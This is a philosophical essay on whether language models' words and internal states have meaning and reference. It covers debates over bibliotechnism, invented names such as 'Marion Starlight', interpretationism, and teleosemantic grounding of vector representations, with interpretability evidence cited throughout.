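Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can't detect whether its vectors encode language, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, replies that one could tell a similar story about the brain, since the firing of neurons can also be described without mentioning intentions. This shows that describing a system's parts without mentioning meaning isn't enough to rule out intentions, though it doesn't show that models have them.

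"Bat" has the same vector whatever it means only in the table where the model looks up each text token. The model then computes a separate vector for each occurrence from the surrounding text, as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) notes. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) examined this process in three models with between 117 million and 32 billion parameters, comparing each model's states for the same word in pairs of sentences such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". The states differed most in the middle layers.

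Scott and colleagues then took other pairs of sentences and replaced a model's state at the ambiguous word in one sentence with its state from the other. When they did this in an early layer, on average 23% to 41% of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the other sentence. The figure was 56% to 79% for the middle layers and about 95% for the late ones. A close match is to be expected in the late layers, because a model computes its next token from the final state at the current position. The middle-layer result is better evidence that the difference between the states affects what the model writes next.

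However, the sentences in each pair differ in more than the sense of one word, so the states might reflect the difference in context rather than sense. Studies using *sparse autoencoders*, which break an internal state down into many features with only a few active at a time, give mixed evidence. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that features separated the senses better from around the sixth layer. But *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that 18% to 32% of the active features in each layer of GPT-2 did not distinguish between senses of the same word. We should expect some features to follow the spelling, since a model has to get that right too. Either way, the claim that models have no internal difference between the two kinds of bat is wrong.

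Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim about training is harder to assess. They say that because a model learns only by predicting tokens, any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together. If you ask Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, which is near the university. According to them, a model has no memories of these places.

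But a system's training task doesn't determine everything it learns, as Michael's example of unit tests showed. To answer "Where was the man who proved incompleteness born?", you first have to work out that the man is Gödel. *Before the Word* (2026) describes research by Biran and colleagues on questions like this, in which models identified the unnamed person or thing in early layers and took the second step later. Moving a state from a later layer back to an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. So models can take an intermediate step that is at least a little like Sita's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the state concerns only the word "Gödel" and how it goes with other words. The experiment doesn't rule this out, so their claim about training remains open.

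Randomness, by contrast, seems irrelevant to whether a model's output means anything. A setting called *temperature* controls how often a model chooses tokens other than the most likely one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast this with Sita, who may word her answer in several ways, but only in ways that express the same thing. But engineers can set the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses the most likely token. If randomness were what made the output meaningless, the output would then be meaningful, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye presumably wouldn't accept that.

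A model that picks one token at random may also represent some of its later words in advance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found features for a word that a model had not yet written, and changing these features changed which word it wrote. But when a model was made to write a different noun, it less often changed the preceding article to match, so the evidence that it prepares for the noun is weaker. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that only one of the models it tested, Gemma-3-27B, had a state at a line break that influenced later words in this way. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) warns that a state can contain information about later text without the model using it as a plan. Some models seem to plan a little, but the reply about temperature doesn't depend on this.

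### Which Muhammad, and which Georgia?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use their claim about vectors against Cappelen and Dever, who suggest that a system's output can refer to the main source of the information it received in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but the name has only one vector. The system's information about the name either has no main source, or its main source is a famous boxer. If the source is the boxer, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer.

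This example isn't convincing, because the chatbot has to get the customer's name from his message or records, and that text connects the name with him, whatever the model learned about the boxer.

There is also evidence that models distinguish between things that share a name. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's states for a name form a separate cluster for each thing the name refers to. In Llama-2 7B, the states for the country of Georgia and the US state were mixed together at the start but clearly separate by layer 8. Each cluster contained mentions from many sentences, so this is better evidence that the states reflect whom or what the text is about than a comparison of two sentences. But Sakata and colleagues used the correct answers to select which dimensions of the states to compare, so the clusters show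 only that the states contain the information. They also inserted a state for a mention of, say, San Diego into a question about whether X refers to San Diego or San Francisco. A larger model, Llama-2 13B, answered about 74% of such questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that respond to a particular person or place. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the effect of the neuron for Barack Obama reduced the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump hardly changed. They saw a similarly selective loss for 131 of 200 people, places and other things. They also replaced names in questions with "X" and activated one of these neurons. For 63% of 109 questions the model could normally answer, its five most likely answers then included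 a correct one, compared with 2% when they activated the wrong neuron.

Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, so that neuron doesn't respond to only one string. Yona and colleagues found one candidate neuron for "Muhammad" and another for "Muhammad Ali", but neither passed their test of whether suppressing it had the right effect. They found the same neuron for "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid", which suggests some of these neurons respond partly to the word the names share. The effects were also weaker in the other six models they tried.

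Suppose you tell a chatbot that you are going to Tbilisi and ask for the highest mountain in Georgia. It replies, "The highest mountain in Georgia is Brasstown Bald", which is true of the US state but not of the country. What determines which Georgia the word "Georgia" refers to in its reply?

Your question and the rest of the conversation are about the country, so if they determine what "Georgia" refers to, the answer is false. But suppose researchers find that the model's internal state at "Georgia" is the one it normally has when the text is about the US state, and that replacing it with the one it normally has when the text is about the country makes the model name Shkhara, the country's highest mountain. Then the internal state explains why the model wrote what it did, as Sita's concept explains why she said "bat". Stone and Stojnić's view suggests that the word therefore refers to the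 US state and the answer is true but irrelevant, as it would be if an absent-minded friend had said it. This seems right. The surrounding text usually matters because it affects the internal state, and in most conversations both point to the same referent.

If a model writes "Georgia is beautiful in spring" with no text before it, its internal state may not favour either the country or the US state. Then perhaps "Georgia" doesn't refer to either of them, but this problem doesn't affect other sentences.

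Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that nothing determines which bearer a name refers to when a model uses it, because the model has no intentions. But they describe a case in which Sita overhears "A bat is stuck in the window" without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later says, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window". They accept that what she reports depends on the earlier speaker's intentions, not hers, though they think that such cases are rare and that Sita is deferring. Still, if someone else's intention can determine which of two meanings Sita's word has, a model that repeats a name from your question might not need its own intention for the name to refer to one bearer rather than another.

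### What is left of the argument

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with externalists that you can refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him. Lucy, their version of Luke, reads the false claim about incompleteness on a web page and repeats it to her teacher. They say she implicitly defers to whoever wrote the page. Her deference consists in having acquired a concept of Peano from the page, one that she can combine with other concepts and that explains why she uses his name. If she later called her aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept. They think a general intention to speak like one's community isn't enough, because it doesn't determine which of the two kinds of bat a speaker means. A causal connection isn't enough either, because most effects don't represent their causes.

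This account of Lucy's deference doesn't mention any contact with Peano. A model, too, may have internal states that it acquired because people wrote about Peano, that it combines with other states, and that help explain why it prints his name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to say why Lucy's state is a concept of Peano and the model's isn't. Their claims about tokenisation, vectors and randomness don't explain this, because they are wrong or irrelevant. They could reply that a set of vectors can be interpreted in many ways, but so can patterns of neurons. Or they could reply that Lucy has other concepts that come from seeing and touching things. That would be a real difference, but they would then be relying on the argument about contact with the world, which they distinguish from their own.

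One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments doesn't rely on any details of how models work. They imagine people who speak English*, a language with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and produce the same strings. They conclude that models respond to patterns that usually accompany meaning, not to meaning itself.

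A model trained only on text would probably produce the same strings whatever the words in its training text meant, but it doesn't follow that its output is meaningless. An externalist can say that the same strings would have different meanings in each case, as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth. A photocopier would also make the same marks whatever the words on the page meant, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful. They say the copy is meaningful because the copier preserves her text, whereas a model produces new sentences. That difference is important, but it doesn't make the copier any more sensitive to meaning than the model.

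On a conceptual-role theory, a model might mean *and* by "and" if it follows the usual rules, such as inferring "A" from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND gate has the same structure, since its output is on only when both of its inputs are on, but its output doesn't mean anything. The rules give "and" its meaning only if A and B stand for things that can be true or false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have argued that a model's sentences can't be true or false. This reply works against someone who thinks the rules are enough by themselves, but not against someone who thinks the sentences joined by "and" get their meaning from the history of their words.

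### Why the output seems meaningful

People learn a lot from chatbots' output, which is surprising if it means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with what they call *ersatz meaning*. When you read a chatbot's answer, you in effect pretend that a competent speaker of English wrote it. Suppose you ask whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. They think there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal or the club. You take it to mean the animal because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false, and because that reading is most likely to teach you something.

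On this view, a chatbot can't give testimony, which is how we usually learn from what people say. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how we do learn from chatbots. We can learn from things that don't have meaning in the way words do, such as tree rings. But to read tree rings you have to know how trees grow, while to learn from a chatbot you mostly need to know English. The obvious explanation is that people used these words with their English meanings in the training text, and that training preserved much of how they used them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this and still say that the chatbot's words have only ersatz meaning.

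Their view has an awkward consequence when a chatbot makes a mistake, though. Suppose a chatbot is asked about flying mammals and answers that a typical bat weighs a little over a kilogram. That is far too heavy for most of the animals but about right for a cricket bat. You could take the sentence to be about cricket bats and learn something true, but it seems clear that you would be misunderstanding it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to deny this, because they think that without a speaker's intention there is nothing to misunderstand.

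## Names that a model invents

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful, but they think a language model is different because it writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), try to explain how new sentences could inherit their meaning from old ones, so that a model would need no more of a mind than a photocopier does to produce meaningful text. They think this explanation works for most of what a model writes, but that names the model has invented are a serious problem for it.

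### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that a language model is a *cultural technology*, like a library or a printing press, which passes on information that people already have. The writer Ted Chiang compares prompting a model to searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling what comes next. Lederman and Mahowald's version of this idea, *bibliotechnism*, holds that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

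When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name has *basic reference*, because an agent (something with beliefs, desires and intentions) produced it directly. The same name in a printed copy of the biography has *derivative reference*, because it comes from a token that already referred to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that only agents can produce basic reference, so if bibliotechnism is true, a model's words refer derivatively or not at all.

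Luke's word "Peano" also depends on earlier uses, but its reference is basic in this sense because Luke is an agent using the name himself. Lederman and Mahowald distinguish his place in a Kripkean chain from the relation between a copy and its original. Grindrod asks whether a model without beliefs or intentions could use words meaningfully in its own right. This definition rules that out from the start, and he doesn't want to settle the matter by stipulation. The stipulation seems harmless, though, as long as nobody takes "derivative" to mean "not real".

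### From a photocopier to a language model

Suppose a page of a biography of Shakespeare blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that derivative reference needs the right causal connection with an original, but doesn't need anyone to supervise the copying.

They then consider very simple language models called *n-gram models*, which choose each word according to how often it follows the previous n − 1 words in their training text. If n is 1,000, the previous 999 words will almost never occur together in more than one place, so the model copies whatever comes next there, and its output is as meaningful as a photocopy.

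A *unigram* model, for which n is 1, ignores the previous words. In effect, it repeatedly copies a word picked at random from its training text. Each name it copies refers to whatever the original referred to. But the model nearly always produces gibberish, and if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence means nothing. They would say the same even if, by a further coincidence, it had copied every word from a single original sentence. The words are together by accident, as they would be if the wind blew sand into the shape of a sentence.

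A *bigram* model does a little better. When it writes "Shakespeare wrote plays", it produces "wrote" because that word often follows "Shakespeare", and "plays" because that word often follows "wrote". But it would have been just as likely to write "plays" after "Einstein wrote". A *trigram* model uses both earlier words, but has the same problem with slightly longer sentences. Lederman and Mahowald think that these models can produce meaningful short phrases, but that their longer sentences probably don't mean anything.

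This removes a difficulty for Grindrod and Koch, whose accounts of reference seemed to apply to a bigram model as well. On Lederman and Mahowald's view, those accounts don't need to exclude the bigram model, because its word "Peano" can refer to Peano even if its sentences don't say anything about him.

### What holds a new sentence together

Meaningful words alone therefore don't make a new sentence meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces any names in a sentence with others chosen at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has thought it before, but it seems meaningful. Although the name and the rest of the sentence come from different places, the program reliably preserves the sentence's grammatical structure.

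They say that such a program is *causally sensitive* to grammatical structure. As a rough test of whether a program is causally sensitive to some property P, they ask two questions:

1. If the program received data that had P, would it reliably produce output that had P?
2. If it received data that lacked P, would it reliably produce output that lacked P?

A language model is causally sensitive to grammar too, but that isn't enough to make its sentences meaningful. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. This is a problem for Green, who thinks that sensitivity to grammar gives a model's output its usual meaning. Lederman and Mahowald suggest *intelligibility* instead. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand a token of it in line with the conventions of English. "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is false but intelligible.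 Even a sentence formed by the wind is intelligible, though it isn't meaningful.

Suppose a language model writes "Peano never owned an aardvark", a sentence that doesn't occur in its training text. The words all come from people's earlier uses of them. We apply the test to find out whether the whole sentence is meaningful. The model passes the first part because models trained on ordinary English nearly always produce text that an English speaker can understand. It passes the second because it would produce gibberish if we trained it on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald therefore conclude that its sentence is derivatively meaningful. A unigram model fails the first part, because it turns intelligible text into gibberish.

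Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same objection here as about meaning, that models respond only to patterns that usually accompany it. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that a photocopier responds to ink and still reliably prints words when it receives words. That seems a good answer, since a machine can respond to a complicated property only by responding to simpler ones.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also suggest that Lederman and Mahowald may have established only ersatz meaning, because an intelligible string is just one that somebody could interpret. But besides intelligibility, Lederman and Mahowald require the words to come from earlier meaningful uses, which is why a sentence formed by the wind doesn't count.

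### Marion Starlight

This requirement is a problem for new names. Models build words out of smaller chunks, so they can write names that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, to pick a historical person and give true facts about that person under an unrelated, made-up name. The two researchers would then try to guess who it was.

ChatGPT wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy and played a critical role in the French Revolution. Marion became increasingly paranoid, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. But if nobody had ever called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", the model had no earlier reference to copy. They call this the *novel reference problem*.

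In Lederman and Mahowald's other example, a model draws a new picture with typed characters, names parts of it, and then uses the names to describe it. They don't report testing this, but they cite experiments suggesting that models could do it. Suppose a model draws a house and calls the roof "Zib" and the door "Oko". When it writes "Zib is wider than Oko", it seems to be writing about the roof and the door. Nobody could have referred to that roof or door earlier, because they didn't exist until the model drew them.

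### Looking for a human intention

If bibliotechnism is true and these names refer, their reference must still come from people. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might provide it, starting with those who rate a chatbot's answers during training. Like Grindrod, they doubt that this training makes the difference, and conjecture that models without it could perform the naming task well enough. In any case, the raters had presumably never seen the name "Marion Starlight", so they can't have had an intention about that name in particular.

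The designers could have had a more general intention. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the number stands for that temperature because of how the maker intended the display to work. Wheeler explains a chatbot's words in a similar way. But suppose one team builds a model to estimate the probabilities of sentences, and another team builds an identical model as a chatbot. On this account, only the chatbot's invented names would refer, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd.

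Perhaps the user's intentions matter instead, since the user might intend the new name to refer to whoever best fits the model's description. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald imagine that a unigram model generates random prompts for a language model, and one happens to be identical to their request. If the language model gave the same answer, they think that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although there was no user. This judgement is less secure than their others. On their own account, the random prompt isn't a request, because its words are together by accident, and people may have no clear intuitions about a reply to such a prompt.

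Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader a more promising source of the name's reference. On a simple theory, the name refers to Robespierre because readers would understand it that way. But if someone writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" on a beach and the wind makes the same marks nearby, readers will understand both in the same way, although only the person's sentence means anything. Cappelen and Dever can probably avoid giving the wind's marks a meaning, because they favour interpretations that give people knowledge, and the wind is too random to provide any.

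Lederman and Mahowald imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like the English word "rain". Anyone who noticed the pattern could use the croak to predict the weather, so Cappelen and Dever's view seems to imply that the croak has the linguistic meaning of "rain", though intuitively it doesn't.

Cappelen and Dever could reply that they use knowledge only to choose among theories of reference, and that the best theory might require words to come from earlier speakers. This would exclude the frog, but it might also exclude "Marion Starlight". They could instead require only that the surrounding words come from earlier speakers. "Marion Starlight" would meet this requirement, but the frog's croak wouldn't, because it isn't part of a text.

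### Names introduced by description

A baptism can use a description, so the words around a new name may explain its reference even without a reader. "French Revolution" and "Committee of Public Safety" already refer when the model writes them, so they could help to describe Robespierre, and that description could make him the referent of "Marion Starlight". This requires earlier uses of the words in the description, but not of the name.

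The explanation works best when a text introduces a name explicitly. Suppose a model writes, "Let Zorvex be the largest prime number below 100. Zorvex is odd." If the first sentence is derivatively meaningful, it is hard to see why "Zorvex" would not stand for 97. Similarly, a model can write that it will call the roof in its picture "Zib". If the model explains its names like this, the names in the picture may be easier to account for than "Marion Starlight", although Lederman and Mahowald think the picture makes their problem sharper.

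They could object that, on the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. But they have argued that a model's sentence can inherit its meaning without any intention. If "Peano never owned an aardvark" can, it seems that "Let Zorvex be the largest prime number below 100" can too.

"Marion Starlight" is harder to explain this way because ChatGPT didn't define the name but only used it in a series of claims, which may not single out Robespierre. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also served on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine on the same day he did. Robespierre is also better known for his speeches than for any pamphlet. If the name referred to whoever best fitted the claims, a few mistakes about Robespierre could make it a name for Saint-Just. Kripke used results like this against the description theory.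 In a guessing game, the right answer is the person the other player has in mind, even if that player gets some of the facts wrong.

But a language model may not have anyone in mind when it starts writing. It produces one token at a time, and its first few details might fit several revolutionaries. In that case, only the description could determine whom the name refers to, and if it fits several people equally well, the name may not refer to anyone.

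Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a version of bibliotechnism on which their account of ordinary words is right but invented names are meaningless. They think its drawback is that we would have to treat apparently meaningful text as meaningless. The drawback may be smaller than this, because "Marion Starlight" could have a meaning without a referent, as "Santa Claus" does. However, we would then have to deny that ChatGPT had stated facts about anyone.

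### Crediting the model with intentions

Another solution is to give up bibliotechnism and say that the model intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. Its use of the name would then have basic reference, which Kripke's theory could explain in the same way as when a person introduces a new name.

According to *interpretationism*, a view that Lederman and Mahowald associate with Davidson and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't also have to be conscious or have a particular kind of internal state. Lederman and Mahowald judge the explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances they cover, and how easy they are to work out.

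Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy but almost useless, since you have no independent way to tell when the apple will want to fall. But if you know that your friend wants coffee, you can predict that she will buy some, that she won't want more after several cups, and that she may want it again tomorrow. Although atomic physics would in principle be more accurate, you couldn't use it to make these predictions.

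Lederman and Mahowald think that some interpretationists will put language models on your friend's side of this contrast. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like, it might answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. You could explain this answer by the model's weights and training data, but it is much easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has general beliefs about such people. If it makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, you can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. By contrast, you can predict ELIZA's replies, and especially its mistakes, better by treating it as a lookup table than by supposing that it has beliefs.

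The same approach suggests a test of whether the model intended "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. If it did, it should accept "Robespierre" as the correct guess and give 1794 as the year of Marion's death. Before making a guess, you could also ask the model a hundred times who Marion is, starting from the same text each time. If it always answered "Robespierre", this would support the hypothesis. If it often answered "Saint-Just", this would count against both the hypothesis and the claim that the name refers to Robespierre.

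Lederman and Mahowald say that the novel reference problem provides some evidence that models have intentions in the interpretationist's sense, because otherwise we must either change our theory of how people and machines introduce names or deny that these names are meaningful. If a description can introduce a name without anyone's intention, this evidence is weaker than they suggest. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the interpretationist solution as an extension of bibliotechnism, but that solution contradicts bibliotechnism's claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

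### Doubts about interpretationism

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. You could predict its replies well by supposing that it had beliefs and intentions, whereas searching the database yourself would be impractical. Interpretationism therefore seems to imply that Blockhead has beliefs, which many people find absurd. As Millière and Buckner note, language models aren't Blockheads, because they produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But this doesn't answer the objection that behaving as if you had intentions isn't enough for having them.

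One can also accept that talk of a model's intentions is useful but treat it as a convenient fiction. Interpretationists see no difference between having an intention and behaving in a way that the intention explains well enough, but someone who doesn't already accept their theory has little reason to agree. Millière and Buckner report that Cappelen and Dever now defend models' intentions more directly, by arguing that we constantly and literally say that chatbots answer questions, and that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions. But the case of ELIZA showed that such habits of speech are weak evidence.

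Another objection is that models don't behave consistently enough. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider models' internal representations and their dispositions to act. Millière and Buckner say that Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence for the representations but think it debatable whether these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt. Interpretationists can allow for some inconsistency, since people contradict themselves too. An intention about a made-up name also needs to last for only one conversation, so it matters less whether the model would answer differently in another.

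### Having something in mind

In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Jessica Pepp looks for a source of meaning less demanding than an intention. According to Pepp, human speech gets its meaning both from the speaker's beliefs and intentions and from the language the speaker uses, while a model's output gets its meaning only from the language. Pepp thinks this difference is important but doesn't make the output's meaning an illusion. However, the language alone can't explain how "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre, because English doesn't yet include that name for him.

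For new names, Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, suggests a more primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp thinks models might have this ability because of how they process their input and the text they generate. Pepp calls the ability "basic reference", but Lederman and Mahowald mean something different by that phrase, since Pepp's notion doesn't require beliefs or intentions.

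The suggestion is most plausible for the typed picture. The roof consists of text that the model processes while it describes the house, so the model is connected with it much more directly than with Robespierre. The user can see the roof too, and can object if the model uses the roof's name for the door. This case is also an exception to Grindrod's claim that models only consume names, because a model that names the roof and then detects something new about it does what Evans thought producers do.

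The model's only source on Robespierre is what people wrote about him. To say that it had him in mind, and not Saint-Just, when it wrote "Marion Starlight", we would need to find something in its internal states at the time that was about Robespierre.

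## Whether the model's internal states refer

A language model only does arithmetic on its internal states. A researcher could interpret one of those states as standing for Robespierre, but a passer-by could also interpret a trail left by ants as a sentence. If the state really is about Robespierre, something other than our interpretation must make it so.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière conclude that some internal states of text-trained models do refer, and that these states give meaning to the words they help to produce. The title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to systems that compute with vectors. They posted a first version in April 2023 and published the final one in February 2026.

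Meaning is *intrinsic*, in their sense, if it doesn't depend on an interpreter. It can still depend on things outside the model, including the model's history. They don't claim that models understand anything. Some cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

### Five things called grounding

People who say that language models lack grounding can mean quite different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

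1. *Referential grounding* connects a representation with what it is about, as the word "Paris" or a map of Paris connects with the city.
2. *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a representation with others that come from perception and movement, such as "football" with the feeling of kicking a ball.
3. *Relational grounding* connects words with other words, such as "bachelor" with "unmarried".
4. *Communicative grounding* is what people do in conversation to make sure that they mean the same thing.
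5. *Epistemic grounding* connects words with a store of knowledge. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, looked up symptoms in a collection of medical rules.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations only with more representations. Harnad wanted some symbols to rest on sensory representations, but then something has to connect the sensory representations with things. The rules of MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing infections, were more symbols. Experiments that match words with pictures also don't connect the words with things. Logical words like "and" may be an exception, in that they may not need referential grounding.

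Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but thinks that a text-trained model can't have it. On this view, living things achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them. But a map of Paris refers to Paris even though nothing matters to the map. Cojocariu could reply that things mattered to the mapmaker. Things also mattered to the people who wrote a model's training text, so the disagreement is partly about what those people can pass on to the model.

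### Information and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from theories of how brain states come to represent things. The first is that the state must carry information about the thing through causal relations. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and certain cells in the visual cortex carry information about edges because edges activate them.

Carrying information isn't enough for an internal state to represent something, because every effect carries some information about its causes. Smoke carries information about fire, but if a smoke machine at a concert makes you think there is a fire, the mistake is yours, not the smoke's. A representation can itself be wrong. For example, when three notched discs make people see the outline of a triangle that isn't there (an illusion called Kanizsa's triangle), cells that normally detect edges fire although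 there is no edge.

The second condition is that a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying this information. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive. Edge-detecting cells exist because detecting edges was useful to earlier animals, and they malfunction when they fire without an edge. The rest of the system must also use the information. Theories that explain representation by function are called *teleosemantic*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Fred Dretske with combining information with function in the 1980s.

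Coelho Mollo and Millière count learning as a kind of selection, even without reproduction, because training keeps the internal patterns that improve a model's score. This standard is easy to meet. In a comment on their 2026 blog post about the paper, Wojciech Kryszak asks what distinguishes a language model from a PID controller, a device that can keep an oven at a set temperature. Engineers also tune the controller's internal states for success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that these states represent temperature, because they don't think representation requires a mind.

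### A state that tracks where a city is

Suppose a number in a model's internal states is high when a text mentions a coastal city and low when it mentions an inland one. The number is low at the word "Madrid". Is the number about the city itself, or only about how people use its name in writing?

It seems to meet the first condition. Madrid is inland, so people rarely write about going to the beach there, and training on that text makes the number low. If Madrid were on the coast, the text would be different and the number would be high. This connection is indirect because it depends on other people. Most people's connection with enriched uranium is indirect in the same way, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that we can still think about uranium. In their 2026 post, they acknowledge that a text-trained model differs substantially from living things because it depends entirely on such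 indirect connections.

The second condition is harder to meet. During pretraining, the number persists because it helps the model predict text. If a hoax filled the training text with descriptions of Madrid's beaches, training would make the number high, and the predictions would improve. Nothing would have gone wrong by the only standard that pretraining applies. This suggests that the number's function is to track what people write about Madrid, which is close to what Butlin said about GPT-3.

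Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a model can have *ultimate* functions besides its *proximate* function of predicting the next token. Their main example is training on people's preferences. Suppose raters are told to prefer the more accurate of two answers, one recommending Madrid's beaches and one explaining that Madrid is far from the sea. Direct preference optimisation then makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less so. A low number at "Madrid" helps the model give the preferred answer, so training favours it. If the number is high after the hoax, it now counts as a mistake about Madrid.

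A model can make many such mistakes and still meet the condition. An animal that often hides when no predator is near still has brain states whose function is to detect predators.

However, raters can fall for a hoax too. If they believe Madrid has beaches, their feedback will reward the wrong number. Arguably, raters usually prefer the right answer because Madrid is inland, so its location explains why the low number survived training. But writers also usually describe Madrid correctly because it is inland, and it isn't clear why the explanation could work through raters' beliefs but not through writers' beliefs. Raters are instructed to prefer what is true and can consult a map, while pretraining treats a novel and an atlas alike, but this looks like a difference of degree. Evolution is stricter than either kind of training, because a frog that snaps at things that aren't food goes hungry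 whatever anyone writes or believes about them.

### Whether prediction could be enough

In its first version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* relied mainly on feedback. It also suggested that a few examples in a prompt can give a model a task about the world, such as giving the colour that a word names. These examples are a weak substitute for selection, because the weights don't change and usually nobody tells the model whether its next answer is right before the internal states disappear.

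A later version adds an argument that pretraining alone might sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. For example, people could write many sentences whose wording depends on the fact that Madrid is inland. A model could memorise each sentence separately, or represent the fact once and use it to predict them all. Representing the fact takes fewer parameters, so training tends to favour states that track the facts behind the text. Søgaard makes a similar point with a line from a Shakespeare sonnet, "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou viewest". Some people can supply the last word from memory, but neither people nor models can memorise everything they read, so they have to guess the rest.

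The argument explains why a model would come to carry information about Madrid, but the hoax is still a problem for it. If every text mentioned the beaches, the most economical state would represent Madrid as a seaside city. An economical model of *Snow White* would likewise include a state for the poisoned apple, though no such apple exists. What a state tracks may depend on what actually explains the pattern in the text, which is a city in Madrid's case and a story in the apple's. Coelho Mollo and Millière are cautious about the argument and think it works best for limited domains with strict rules, such as board games.

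Lederman and Mahowald object to making feedback so important. They read the 2023 version as saying that current models achieve referential grounding essentially only if they have had feedback training. On their own account, even a unigram model's words refer, so reference requires no training beyond counting words.

This is a good objection to the claim that *words* need feedback in order to refer. It doesn't show that any internal state refers without feedback, since a unigram model has only a table of word frequencies, and nobody would say that an entry in the table was about Shakespeare. So feedback might matter to a model's internal states even if it doesn't matter to its words. The two accounts do conflict over new sentences. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a human author can explain why a photocopy is meaningful but not why a model's new sentences are, so they look for that explanation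 in the model's internal states. Lederman and Mahowald think a new sentence can inherit its meaning from many authors at once.

Søgaard has a different objection to the view that a model must be trained on feedback to refer. Suppose a pretrained model already answers so well that feedback training leaves every weight unchanged. The models before and after this training are identical, but on this view only the later one refers. If people copied both and shared the copies online, whether a copy refers would depend on which model it came from, which Søgaard calls absurd.

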